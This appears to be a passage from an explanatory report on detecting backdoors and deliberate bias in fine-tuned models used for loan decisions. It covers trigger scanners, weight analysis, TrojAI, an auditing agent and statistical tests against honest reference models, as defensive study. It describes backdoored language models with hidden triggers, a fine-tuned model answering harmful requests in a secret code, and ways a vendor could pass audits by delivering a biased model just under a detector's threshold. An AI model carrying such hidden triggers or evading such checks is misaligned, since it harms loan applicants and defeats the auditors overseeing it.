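The test conditions favoured the scanner. Half of the 2,600 training examples for the hostile reply contained the trigger, so each model had well over a thousand chances to memorise it. Souly and colleagues needed at most 90 poisoned examples for their German backdoor, and a model trained on so few may reproduce them less often. If a vendor writes a backdoor directly into the weights, the model has no poisoned examples to reproduce.

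A language model that judges loans would also need a different final check. Suppose it answers "approve" or "refuse" and approves 27% of applications, as the untuned Gemma 3 did. Without a trigger, two of its answers would match 61% of the time (0.27² + 0.73²). A trigger that got every application approved would raise the similarity from 0.61 to 1, and this change of 0.39 would be too small for the scanner to flag the model. The bank could instead count how many refusals each candidate trigger turns into approvals. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect users to design other such checks. But as with *BadFair*, a trigger that worked for only one group could go unnoticed.

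### Triggers defined by meaning

The scanner looks for a fixed string, but a trigger can also be a topic or an attitude. For example, a lender's language model that reads loan descriptions might approve anyone who mentions a wedding, however they phrase it. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and it may miss other types of backdoor. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

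*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a small test of the scanner's basic idea on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 short texts from the model without giving it a prompt. Only one was related to the trigger. It asked about the title of the fourth book and would not have set off the backdoor because it wasn't obsessive. The researchers did not test Microsoft's full procedure, but its later steps have no trigger text to analyze if the model's outputs don't contain the trigger.

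Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger either. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a description of the bad behaviour. They searched for changes to the model's internal numbers that would produce the behaviour, then tried to work out what those changes meant. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A bank would start with less information, since it would not know what behaviour to look for.

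### Comparing a model with others of known origin

Berta and colleagues study image classifiers whose trigger is a natural kind of picture from outside the classifier's normal task, and they don't search for a particular string or pattern. They propose that a consumer protection authority pose as a customer of a company that trains models. The authority supplies the data and the training instructions, then examines the model it gets back. It can't check the model by repeating the training and comparing the files, because rounding and parallel computing make the results differ even when the company hasn't tampered with the training.

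The authority therefore trains a pool of reference models, some clean and some with planted backdoors. The clean ones differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data, so the differences among them show how much variation to expect from an honest company. The authority then measures the distance between models, meaning how differently they respond to a set of test inputs. The suspect model's score is its median distance from the clean models, and a score above a threshold counts as evidence of a backdoor.

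To set the threshold, the authority picks the value that maximises

J = TPR + TNR − 1

on its own pool. TPR is the share of poisoned models it flags, and TNR is the share of clean models it passes. A perfect threshold gives J = 1, and random guessing gives 0.

The choice of test inputs matters because a backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary pictures. The most reliable method generates inputs from the models themselves and pushes them away from the clean data, towards the region where a hidden behaviour would be. It works best if the authority asks the company to use adversarial training, which teaches a model to give the same answer when someone slightly alters an input. With these choices, Berta and colleagues could "often" separate clean and poisoned models completely. They needed fewer than 30 reference models, while some earlier detectors that also learn from a pool of models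 needed more than 1,000.

This approach suits a regulator better than a bank, because a bank that knew the right training recipe and could train two dozen reference models would have little reason to hire Snoogle. The test also covers only the model that the regulator receives. A company that put a backdoor in one job out of 50, chosen at random, would pass 49 out of 50 tests even if the detector never made a mistake.

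### Reading the weights

Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The auditor needs the suspect's weights, the trusted base model it was fine-tuned from, and about half a dozen clean fine-tunes of the same base. Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect's gives a table of changes, ΔW, for each part of the network.

If fine-tuning taught the model to respond to one particular token, the early layers should have changed in a way that affects this token more than others. For every token k in the vocabulary, Khilar calculates

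σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖.

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches a given layer of the trusted base model. Multiplying it by ΔW gives the effect of fine-tuning on that token, and the double bars denote the size of that effect.

On their own, these scores are almost useless. Fine-tuning a given base model tends to amplify the same tokens regardless of the training data, so the scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore standardises each score:

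z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

The mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) come from comparing the clean fine-tunes with one another. A high z means this fine-tune changed the token's effect by an unusually large amount. The method ranks tokens by their highest z across the early layers and returns the top one that consists of at least three letters.

One test model had learned to agree with a user's wrong answers about capital cities when the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoored models counted in the main result, which were built on two base models. But the 14 models used only six different trigger phrases, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of their training examples. Khilar tested no model with more than half a billion weights.

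An auditor can also use these scores to detect whether a model has a backdoor, by flagging any model whose highest score exceeds those of clean models. The original version of this method wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they were trained at a different learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights. Rescaling the changes to a standard size removed both false alarms, and the method still flagged every backdoored model in that test.

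Finding the trigger this way doesn't show how to remove it. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the marks in those weights accompany the backdoor without causing it. The method would also miss the trigger in the Snoogle story because it discards tokens made of digits. An auditor of loan models would have to change that rule and measure the false alarms again.

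Other weight-based detectors report only whether a backdoor is present. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) calibrated a classifier on clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones, then tested it on 50 more poisoned adapters. (LoRA is a common type of adapter.) Half the backdoors responded to rare tokens and half to context. Khilar notes that detectors of this kind can need 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. A bank would have to make the poisoned ones itself, and they might not resemble a real attacker's work.

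The difference between a clean and a poisoned adapter can be tiny. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reduces each adapter's weights to a single number. Among adapters of rank 16 (the rank sets how many weights an adapter adds), this number, in ten-thousandths, was at most 1.052 for the four clean adapters and at least 1.062 for the 30 poisoned ones, so a cut-off at 1.052 separated them perfectly. At rank 8, where all the numbers are smaller, the same cut-off missed all three poisoned adapters. At rank 32, every adapter was above it, including the clean ones. An adapter's settings file normally gives its rank, but a tester also needs clean adapters of that rank to set the right cut-off.

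Larger models are a more serious problem. Khilar reports that one such detector separated poisoned adapters from clean ones with an AUC of 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights, but only 0.65 on one with 7 billion. If the scores of the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.65 would catch only about 4% of poisoned adapters at a false positive rate of 1%. The mortgage study used Gemma 3, which is larger than either of these models.

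### What the TrojAI programme found

TrojAI, a much larger programme, reached a similar conclusion about weight analysis. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started it in 2020. Teams competed to find backdoors in models that the organisers had prepared and kept hidden, first in image classifiers and later in language models and other systems. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), found that weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the tester had reference models. The method was much less effective on large, complex models because the signs of a backdoor were no longer statistically significant.

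Trigger inversion needed far more computing power but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as the models got larger. But Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible texts to search and an attacker can use an abstract concept or the context of a conversation as a trigger. They conclude that these models make traditional detection methods obsolete.

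This result and Microsoft's 36 out of 41 mostly concern different problems, so they conflict less than they seem to. Microsoft's scanner doesn't have to search all possible texts because it gets candidate triggers from the model, and every backdoor in its tests had a fixed trigger phrase. The Harry Potter test and the work of Qin and colleagues are closer to the abstract triggers that concern Reese and colleagues, and the newer methods found little in those cases.

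Detectors also transferred poorly between kinds of models. A method that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to do considerable work to adapt it. Detectors may also work poorly on loan models, and none of the main experiments described here tested one on credit decisions.

The programme also found triggers that nobody had planted, which Reese and colleagues call natural Trojans. A model might learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them, and someone who discovers this shortcut can exploit it like a deliberate backdoor. A credit model could learn a similar shortcut from an odd pattern in old loans. A scanner could correctly report this shortcut, but the bank would be wrong to conclude that the vendor had sabotaged the model.

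### Auditing the whole fine-tuning job

A company that fine-tunes models for customers can examine the training data and the original model as well as the fine-tuned one. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 access to all three. The agent could read and summarise the data, question both models, run code, and measure how many of 330 harmful requests a model answered, with or without a suspected trigger added. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

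The agent has an advantage because it can form a theory from the data and test it. In one attack, the training examples taught a model to answer harmful questions in a secret code, so a filter that checked the examples flagged nothing. The agent worked out the code from three examples and sent the original and fine-tuned models an encoded question about making a bomb. The original model failed to decode it, but the fine-tuned model gave instructions.

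Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight attacks and five harmless fine-tunes of OpenAI models. With each set of tools, they ran 20 audits per fine-tune, for a total of 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless fine-tunes. The detection rate depends on the risk score needed to raise an alarm, so they report it at several false positive rates.

| What the agent could use | Attacks detected with no false positives | Attacks detected at a 1% false positive rate |
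|---|---|---|
| Questions to the two models | 0% | 1.4% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Both, plus harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus data summaries and code | 6.2% | 56.2% |

Access to the training data made the greatest difference. An agent that could only query the models flagged 1.4% of attacks, hardly more than its 1% rate for harmless jobs. A bank that downloads an adapter is usually in this position, because the author rarely publishes the training data. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own records has everything the agent needs.

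The 56.2% detection rate is uncertain because it depends heavily on a single false alarm. With 100 audits of harmless jobs, a 1% false positive rate allows only one, and allowing it raised the full agent's detection rate from 6.2% to 56.2%. The 100 audits also covered only five models. Some alarms about harmless jobs may have been partly justified, since well-meant fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

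The agent was looking for models that help with crime and violence, so its score does not measure how well it would find a rigged loan model. A lender could give it matched pairs of applications instead of harmful requests, but would have to test how often the agent was right.

### What an alarm or a pass is worth

The full agent has a detection rate of 56.2% and a false positive rate of 1%, but the chance that one of its alarms is right also depends on how common bad models are. Suppose one fine-tuned model in 1,000 is bad, and the agent audits 100,000 of them. It flags about 56 of the 100 bad models and 999 of the 99,900 others, so only about 5% of its 1,055 alarms are right.

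In general, if π is the share of models that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then the share of alarms that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

A pass also gives the bank less assurance than it may seem to, because the model was already 99.9% likely to be honest. The agent passes about 44 of the 100 bad models along with 98,901 honest ones, so a pass lowers the risk that a model is bad from 0.1% to about 0.04%.

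| Share of models that are bad | Alarms that are right | Risk that remains after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 1 in 100 | 36% | 0.44% |
| 1 in 10 | 86% | 4.7% |

The figure of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and the share could be very different for adapters from unknown authors than for models from an established vendor. If a bank already has grounds for suspicion, such as a run of strange approvals, the rows nearer the bottom of the table fit its situation better, and it should take an alarm much more seriously.

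If one model in 1,000 is bad, even a detector that catches every bad model needs a false positive rate of about 0.1% for half its alarms to be right. By the 3/n rule, a tester would have to run the detector on 3,000 clean models with no false alarms to establish a rate that low. The experiments used far fewer clean models. The last column below gives the highest false positive rate consistent with each result at 95% confidence.

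| Detector | Bad models flagged | Clean models flagged | Possible false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed reply | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | Up to 21% |
| Khilar's method, rescaled | All | 0 of 6 | Up to 39% |
| Single-number adapter test, rank 16 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 4 | Up to 53% |
| Auditing agent, all tools | 56.2% of 160 audits | 1 of 100 audits | Up to 4.7% |

These limits are rough because the agent's limit assumes that repeated audits of the same five models are independent, and the adapter test's cut-off was set using the same four clean adapters. The true rates may be far lower than the limits, but the tests are too small to show it. One of the 13 clean models came close to setting off Microsoft's scanner because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

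The evidence a detector returns with an alarm can matter more than its error rates. If a scanner returns a candidate trigger, the bank can add it to a few hundred refused applications. If most of them become approvals, the bank has found a serious fault, however rare bad models are. If the decisions don't change, the test has taken only an hour. The auditing agent also returns evidence that a person can check, such as the decoded bomb instructions. An adapter classifier returns only a score, so after an alarm the bank has to either reject a model that probably has no backdoor or investigate further.

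A pass can't be checked this way. In experiments, attackers who knew how a detector worked have defeated it, so a detection rate measured on attackers who weren't trying to evade the detector is too high for attackers who are. A pass also applies only to the model as scanned, not to versions fine-tuned later.

### Why a standing bias gives a trigger scanner nothing to find

A trigger scanner looks for an input that switches a model from its normal behaviour to something else. With a standing bias, the unfair decisions are the normal behaviour. If a model refused most applicants from one district, Microsoft's scanner would compare its answers with and without each candidate string, but the refusals would appear in both sets, so the comparison would not reveal them. In its scoring, the scanner also looks for a sudden collapse into one reply, whereas a biased model still evaluates each application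 but applies a stricter standard to some people.

A bias based on names comes closest to having a trigger, because changing the name can change the decision. But the adapter that Tripathy and Buckmann trained on mortgage applications also worked on names that weren't in its training data. The bias covers a class of names, each of which might have only a small effect on the weights. Khilar's method looks for individual tokens that stand out, so it could miss all of them. If it did return a common surname, an auditor might dismiss it as noise. A matched-pair audit would test for the bias more directly.

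If the bias depends on income patterns, job histories or combinations of ordinary facts, there may be no trigger word to recover. An agent that reads the training data could notice that one district's applicants were refused far more often than others with similar finances, but it would have to decide whether the records reflected prejudice or real differences in repayment. The tester could also use Berta and colleagues' method of training a pool of honest models on the same data and compare how each one treats the district, but the honest models would also differ from one another.

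## Telling deliberate bias from ordinary variation

Models trained honestly on the same loan records can reject different applicants even when their test scores match, and some of these differences hurt one group more than others. A bank that finds a gap between groups therefore needs to know how large a gap could arise by chance in an honest vendor's model.

### Many models with the same score

Researchers use the term model multiplicity when many models have about equal accuracy but decide individual cases differently. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives a small example with 100 cases and two yes-or-no facts about each. Four simple rules each get 75 cases right, but any two of them disagree on 50 cases, and all four never agree on the same case.

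Marx and colleagues compare a baseline model with every rival whose error rate is at most ε higher. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if the owner replaced the baseline with a single rival. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one rival would give a different decision. If R is the baseline's error rate, then

discrepancy ≤ 2R + ε.

The invented lender's honest model has an error rate of 10%, so another model with the same accuracy could disagree with it on up to 20% of applications. In the test of 10,000 applicants, each model makes 1,000 errors. If those errors fall on entirely different applicants, the models disagree on 2,000 of them.

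Marx and colleagues also measured multiplicity on COMPAS, a set of US criminal records used to study predictions of reoffending. A model 1% less accurate than the best one disagreed with it about more than 17% of the people, and choosing among models within that 1% margin could change the prediction for 44%. The researchers searched for as much disagreement as possible, so these figures show how much someone could change predictions by choosing a model deliberately. Chance alone would usually produce less disagreement.

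The choice among equally accurate models also affects how groups are treated. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) builds on work by Black and colleagues to argue that a company can almost always find a model that is less discriminatory than its current one and just as accurate. By the same reasoning, a more discriminatory model with the same accuracy usually exists too. A vendor that wants a biased model may therefore be able to get one without planting anything, by training several models honestly and delivering the one it prefers.

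Language models that work on loan tables vary as well. According to *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (2024), models fine-tuned from the same original can score about the same and still make conflicting predictions for the same person. Changing the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run, is enough to cause these conflicts.

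### How much honest models vary

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how much models vary when nobody is choosing among them. They drew 101 random samples from the same training data, trained a model on each, and checked how often the models agreed about each test case. If B₀ of the B models give one answer and B₁ give the other, the self-consistency for that case is

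SC = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

The chance that two randomly chosen models agree is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. On COMPAS, this chance was below 0.7 for about half the test cases, meaning the models split roughly 83 to 18 or closer. It was close to 0.5 for nearly a quarter, so the prediction for those people depended on which model was used. The average differences in error rates between racial groups were nevertheless small.

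Cooper and colleagues also studied 244,107 mortgage records from New York in 2017. The models' average false negative rate (the share of positive cases they wrongly marked as negative) was 10.1% for Hispanic or Latino applicants and 9.4% for everyone else. This 0.7-point gap is small, but it is an average over thousands of models, and a bank would use only one of them. Cooper and colleagues warn that a single model's gap may differ from the average, and they report that error rates for the same group varied widely between individual models on common fairness benchmarks. Their method probably overstates the effect of the seed alone, since each model was also trained on a different sample of records.

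A vendor can add bias with almost no loss of accuracy in cases on which honestly trained models split evenly. On census income data, Cooper and colleagues found that predictions for the least consistent cases were wrong close to 40% of the time. Suppose 20 of the invented lender's 200 minority applicants are cases like these, and an honestly trained model approves ten of them. If the vendor's model refuses all 20, it reverses ten decisions. About six of the original decisions were right, compared with about four of the new ones, so the model loses about two correct answers out of 10,000, while the minority's approval rate falls by five percentage points.

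In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Strobel and colleagues (2023) traced most of the variation in neural networks' group fairness to the order in which training presents the data. Training is especially unstable for groups with few records. By changing the data order for a single pass through the records, they controlled the model's accuracy for each group, with a negligible effect on overall performance. A vendor could use the same method to bias a model deliberately without altering any records or directly editing the model's weights.

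The experiment closest to a bank's fine-tuning comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned adapters and a connecting component for a speech model with six different seeds. All six runs started from the same weights and used the same data. Their error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out recordings similar to the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on recordings from another collection. The seed that did best on the first set did worst on the second.

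D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Many different models can satisfy the training objective equally well, and the objective doesn't determine how they behave on less familiar inputs. The seed also changed how unequally the speech model treated ethnic groups. In a balanced set of nine runs, Ginjala and colleagues compared the seed's effect with that of audio compression, a design choice they expected to matter. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in their main measure of the ethnic gap, and compression for 8.3%. For gender and age, compression mattered much more than the seed. The seed's effect also shrank when the training data was larger and more varied, so a bank has to measure normal variation in its own model rather than use a figure from another.

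Even a finished model can make different decisions on different computers. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept the weights fixed and changed the arithmetic in tests that included California mortgage applications. A common setting that rounds numbers to speed up multiplication changed 41 of 204,204 decisions by a language model with 4 billion weights on one Nvidia chip, and 39 on another. Only 38% of the people affected on either chip were affected on both. None of the planned audit results changed.

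Stronger compression had a larger effect. When Zhang and Chu ran a 24-billion-weight model with 8-bit numbers, it selected 54% of people in an employment task instead of 45%. The gap between men's and women's selection rates fell from 5.67 to 4.17 points, just under the audit's limit of 5. When they adjusted the compressed model to select as many people as the original, it failed the audit again, so compression had not made it fairer in any useful sense. An auditor should still test the version the bank runs.

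### Testing a model against honest ones

Honest training on the same records can produce different models, some more likely than others. A vendor who tampers with training changes how likely each model is.

Suppose a tester flags every model in some set S. Let P(S) be the probability that honest training produces a model in S, and Q(S) the probability that the tampering vendor does. The false positive rate is P(S), and the rate of missed tampering is 1 − Q(S). Their sum is

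1 − (Q(S) − P(S)).

The largest value of Q(S) − P(S) over all sets S is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same model. So the best detector's two error rates add up to one minus the total variation distance, and no amount of computing power can lower that sum.

A tester can train a pool of honest reference models, as Berta and colleagues do, and measure one number for each, such as the gap between two groups' approval rates on the same applications. In an invented example, the honest models' gaps are normally distributed with a mean of 1.0 percentage point and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A one-sided test at the 5% level flags any model whose gap is above 1.0 + 1.645 × 1.5, or about 3.5 points.

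This test easily catches a crude bias. The invented lender's biased model wrongly refused an extra 15% of minority applicants, which would put its gap ten standard deviations above the honest average. But a vendor who wants a biased model can train ten honest models and deliver the one with the widest gap. That gap averages about 3.3 points, which means about 460 more refusals a year among the lender's 20,000 minority applicants than with an average honest model.

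The chosen model passes if all ten gaps are below the threshold, which happens with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The tester can lower the threshold, but then more models with no deliberate bias fail.

| Gap above which the tester flags a model | Honest models flagged | Widest-of-ten models missed | Sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 points | 22.6% | 7.7% | 30.3% |
| 3.5 points | 5.0% | 59.9% | 64.9% |
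| 4.5 points | 1.0% | 90.4% | 91.4% |

No test can do better than the one in the top row. The total variation distance here is about 0.70, so the sum of the two error rates cannot fall below about 30%. Reading the weights would not help either. The vendor trained the chosen model honestly and picked it for its gap, so its weights contain no further sign of how the vendor picked it.

Out of 300 honest models, at least one will almost certainly have a gap between 3.3 and 3.5 points. A vendor who knows the threshold can deliver such a model, knowing that it will pass.

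The buyer can respond by asking for several separately trained models, such as four. If the vendor is honest, the average gap of the four exceeds 2.2 points only 5% of the time. If the vendor picks the model with the widest gap out of ten each time, the average is around 3.3 points and falls below 2.2 less than 2% of the time. Supplying the random numbers, one of the remedies Goldwasser and colleagues discuss, also works against such picking. If the buyer fixes the data and code in advance and then chooses the seed, the vendor has only one model to deliver.

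The test depends on good reference models. If the tester has only ten, their average and standard deviation are uncertain, and allowing for this raises the threshold from 3.5 to about 3.9 points. With one reference model, the tester can conclude very little, because two honestly trained models would differ by up to 4.2 points 95% of the time. Ginjala and colleagues use the same calculation to set a minimum difference between two speech systems. The reference models must come from someone other than the vendor, who could choose those as well. If the training records are biased, every reference model will learn the bias and the suspect model will look normal.

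*AgentFairBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison for language models that make lending decisions, measuring the differences between groups against a noise floor. For a Claude Haiku model, the differences were 0.71 to 0.82 times the floor in all five set-ups. For Llama 3.1, the ratio reached 2.40 in one of the five set-ups, but the interval was 1.22 to 13.83 and a separate randomisation test showed no significant difference. Each result is based on only 12 cases, too few to rule out a moderate bias.

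### How many applications an audit needs

An audit has to measure a gap accurately enough to compare it with ordinary variation. The number of applications this takes depends heavily on whether the auditor uses matched pairs.

Suppose the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap g in approval rates, with the usual 5% significance level. If D is the share of matched pairs in which the two applications get different decisions, the auditor needs about

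n = 7.85 D / g²

pairs. (The number 7.85 comes from the significance level and the 80% chance.) For a one-point gap and 2% of pairs disagreeing, this gives about 1,600 pairs. The auditor would expect 32 pairs to disagree, 24 in one direction and 8 in the other.

If the auditor compares unrelated applicants from two groups instead, and both groups have an approval rate near p, the number needed in each group is about

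n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / g².

At an approval rate of 27%, that is about 31,000 applicants per group, or 62,000 in total, compared with 3,200 applications in the matched audit. Differences in income, debts and credit history between unrelated applicants add a lot of chance variation to each group's approval rate. Pairing removes this variation, so noise comes only from pairs in which the two applications get different decisions.

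The saving shrinks if the model's decisions are less stable. If 5% of pairs disagree, the auditor needs about 3,900 pairs. The size of the gap matters more, because halving it quadruples the size of either audit.

The invented lender gets 20,000 minority applications a year and 49 times as many from everyone else. The larger group makes a gap slightly easier to detect, but if the lender approved 27% of applicants, it would still need about 16,000 minority applications, or nearly ten months' worth, to detect a one-point gap in real decisions. A matched audit takes an afternoon because the auditor can invent the applications.

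The two audits measure different things. If a model never receives the applicant's name, changing the name cannot change its decision, so a matched audit based on names will find no bias. The model could still refuse most people from certain postcodes. A comparison of real applicants would pick up the effect of the postcodes, but also real differences in the groups' finances, which the auditor would then have to separate out.

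A large audit can also make an ordinary gap look suspicious. With 31,000 applicants in each group, the standard error of the gap is about 0.36 points, so an observed gap of one point would be statistically significant. But in the invented case, models built without deliberate bias have an average gap of one point, so the audit shows that the gap is real but gives no reason to suspect the vendor.

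Published error bars usually cover only the variation that comes from the choice of test cases. For Black speakers, the group the speech model served worst, Ginjala and colleagues found that the usual 95% interval was 1.76 points wide, while the error rates from the six seeds spanned 4.68 points. Someone comparing two models with the usual intervals could easily mistake the effect of a different seed for a difference in how the developers treated Black speakers.

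### Hidden behaviour that nobody planted

An attacker can sometimes use a model that nobody has tampered with as if it contained a backdoor. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (Cerreta and Costa, 2026) describes an attack that changes neither the training data nor the weights. The attacker adds a pattern to each picture before sending it to an image classifier, then reads the classifier's answer as the answer to a different question. A search program tries many patterns and keeps the ones that work best. The attacker only needs to be able to send pictures and see the scores.

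Cerreta and Costa tested this on a published filter from Falconsai that separates normal pictures from sexual or violent ones. They searched for patterns that would make the filter mark faces from one group as normal and faces from another as unsafe. In three attempts to separate Black faces from white ones, the filter sorted 73%, 84% and 86% of faces correctly. For gender and for age above or below 25, accuracy was only 64% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Each search took about five hours and up to 26 million queries.

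They attribute the result to biases the filter already had. In 12 runs of the ethnicity task, the winning pattern always made the filter mark white faces as unsafe, and they suggest that its training data may have contained more white people in unsafe pictures. This is weak evidence, because the search rewards a pattern for getting one group labeled "normal" and the other "unsafe". If the program assigned the groups to those labels the same way in every run, the winning patterns would all favor the same group whatever the filter's biases. A pattern that changes brightness and color could also exploit differences in skin tone, even if the filter didn't associate ethnicity with unsafe pictures. The same method also turned a classifier of handwritten digits into one that told two letters apart, and that classifier had no demographic bias to exploit.

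Whatever the mechanism, the attack is hard to classify because somebody deliberately causes the unequal treatment, but the vendor has done nothing wrong. If honestly trained models share the weakness, the suspect model will pass a comparison with them. Cerreta and Costa argue that fairness audits and retraining can help when the bias comes from unbalanced data but are largely ineffective when it comes from the classifier's main task.

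The mortgage study's untampered model also contained signals of race that did not affect its decisions, so a lending model could contain information for such an attack to exploit. An attacker would have to find harmless-looking changes to the application form that make those signals affect the decision. A bank would probably notice 26 million test applications, but an attacker with a copy of a published model could search privately.

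An honest developer can also create something that looks like a planted backdoor. Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned for computer security, can be used to recognise malicious commands in PowerShell, a language for controlling Windows computers. Fine-tuning improved its results on ordinary commands but also made it depend on the usual spelling of suspicious ones, so it missed some malicious commands when an attacker rewrote them without changing what they did. For example, the attacker could replace the name of a download command with its standard abbreviation, "iwr", or change the capitalisation, which PowerShell ignores, in a command that runs hidden code. The original Llama model did not miss these commands.

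An auditor could mistake this fault for sabotage, as with the natural Trojans in the TrojAI programme. Comparing the model with Llama would strengthen that suspicion. A fairer comparison would use other models that honest people had fine-tuned on the same data. If those made the same mistakes, the training data would be the likely cause.

A lender could produce a similar fault by accident. Suppose its past records nearly always describe people without a regular employer as "self-employed", and many of them defaulted. A model fine-tuned on those records might learn to count that word against applicants but treat "freelance" applicants as ordinary employees. If one community mostly used "self-employed" and another mostly used "freelance", the model would treat the two communities differently.

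### From a gap to an intention

The findings that a disparity exists, that it exceeds ordinary variation, and that someone intended it are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence.

| Finding | Evidence needed | Who can usually get it |
|---|---|---|
| The model treats the groups differently | Decisions on enough applications | Anyone who can query the model |
| The difference is larger than honest training would produce | Models retrained on the same data by the same method | Someone with the training data, the method and enough computing power |
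| Someone intended the difference | Altered records and their origin, logs of all training runs, messages, instructions | The vendor or data supplier; a bank with audit rights; a court |

A disparity can far exceed ordinary variation without anyone intending it. An engineer may have merged two tables wrongly, or a supplier may have sent a year of records with the outcomes missing for one region. The retrained models would differ from the delivered one because they did not repeat the mistake. Retraining can show that something unusual happened, but the auditor must then check the records to find out what.

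A vendor can also deliberately choose a disparity that falls within ordinary variation, by training ten equally accurate models and delivering the one with the widest gap. The best evidence against that vendor is logs that cover the discarded models. A vendor choosing at random would deliver the widest-gap model one time in ten, and would do so for all of four customers one time in 10,000. But if the vendor deletes the other nine models and their logs, only a single run that looks honest remains.

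Altered records are easier to interpret. Three hundred invented loans from one contributor, all with false outcomes for the same district, are hard to explain as an accident. The auditor can remove that contributor's records and retrain. If the gap falls back into the normal range, the records caused it, though the auditor must still establish whether the contributor knew they were false. Manipulating the order of the data, as Ganesh and colleagues did, would leave every record correct, so an auditor would need a log of the order and evidence that the vendor had chosen it for its effect.

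A model's decisions alone cannot even show whether it uses a protected characteristic. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) cites two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for everyone in the data. Gender influenced one, and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. An audit of those decisions would give both models the same result, so telling them apart requires access to their inputs and weights, or test applications unlike those in the data.

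Applicants receive the same refusal whether the bias is deliberate or accidental. A bank can therefore correct a harmful disparity as soon as it has established that one exists, without first proving anything about the vendor. It needs evidence about the cause to decide whether to keep working with the vendor, whether to distrust its other models, and whether to sue.

### Intent and effect in US lending law

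US discrimination law treats intent and effect separately. As *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains, disparate treatment means discriminating on purpose or explicitly taking a protected characteristic into account. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral policy has an unjustified or avoidable effect on a protected group. The final step of a disparate-impact case is to determine whether a less discriminatory alternative was available. Retrained models are useful evidence at that step because they show which equally accurate models the lender could have used instead.

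The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is the main federal law on discrimination in credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B, which had referred to an "effects test" since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that removed this test, effective July 21, 2026. The rule states that the Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact, according to the summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

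Under the new rule, a neutral-looking criterion violates the Act only if it is a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone "designed or applied" it intending to favour or harm people on that basis. According to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the bureau reads the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics as not covering effects. It says the older reading, which does cover them, relies too much on the law's legislative history. It also argues that liability for effects could push lenders to balance decisions by race, which might violate the Constitution. NCLC replies that Congress, the courts and regulators had consistently supported the older reading for 50 years.

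Other federal agencies have taken similar steps following a presidential order of April 2025. The Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

Discriminatory effects still matter legally for home loans. Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, which favours the new rule, points out that the rule leaves the Fair Housing Act unchanged. That law covers mortgages, refinancing and other loans secured on homes, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under it. The housing department has proposed repealing its own regulation on these claims, but it cannot overturn the ruling. State discrimination laws also remain in force. The new rule therefore matters most for credit cards, personal loans, car finance and some business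 lending.

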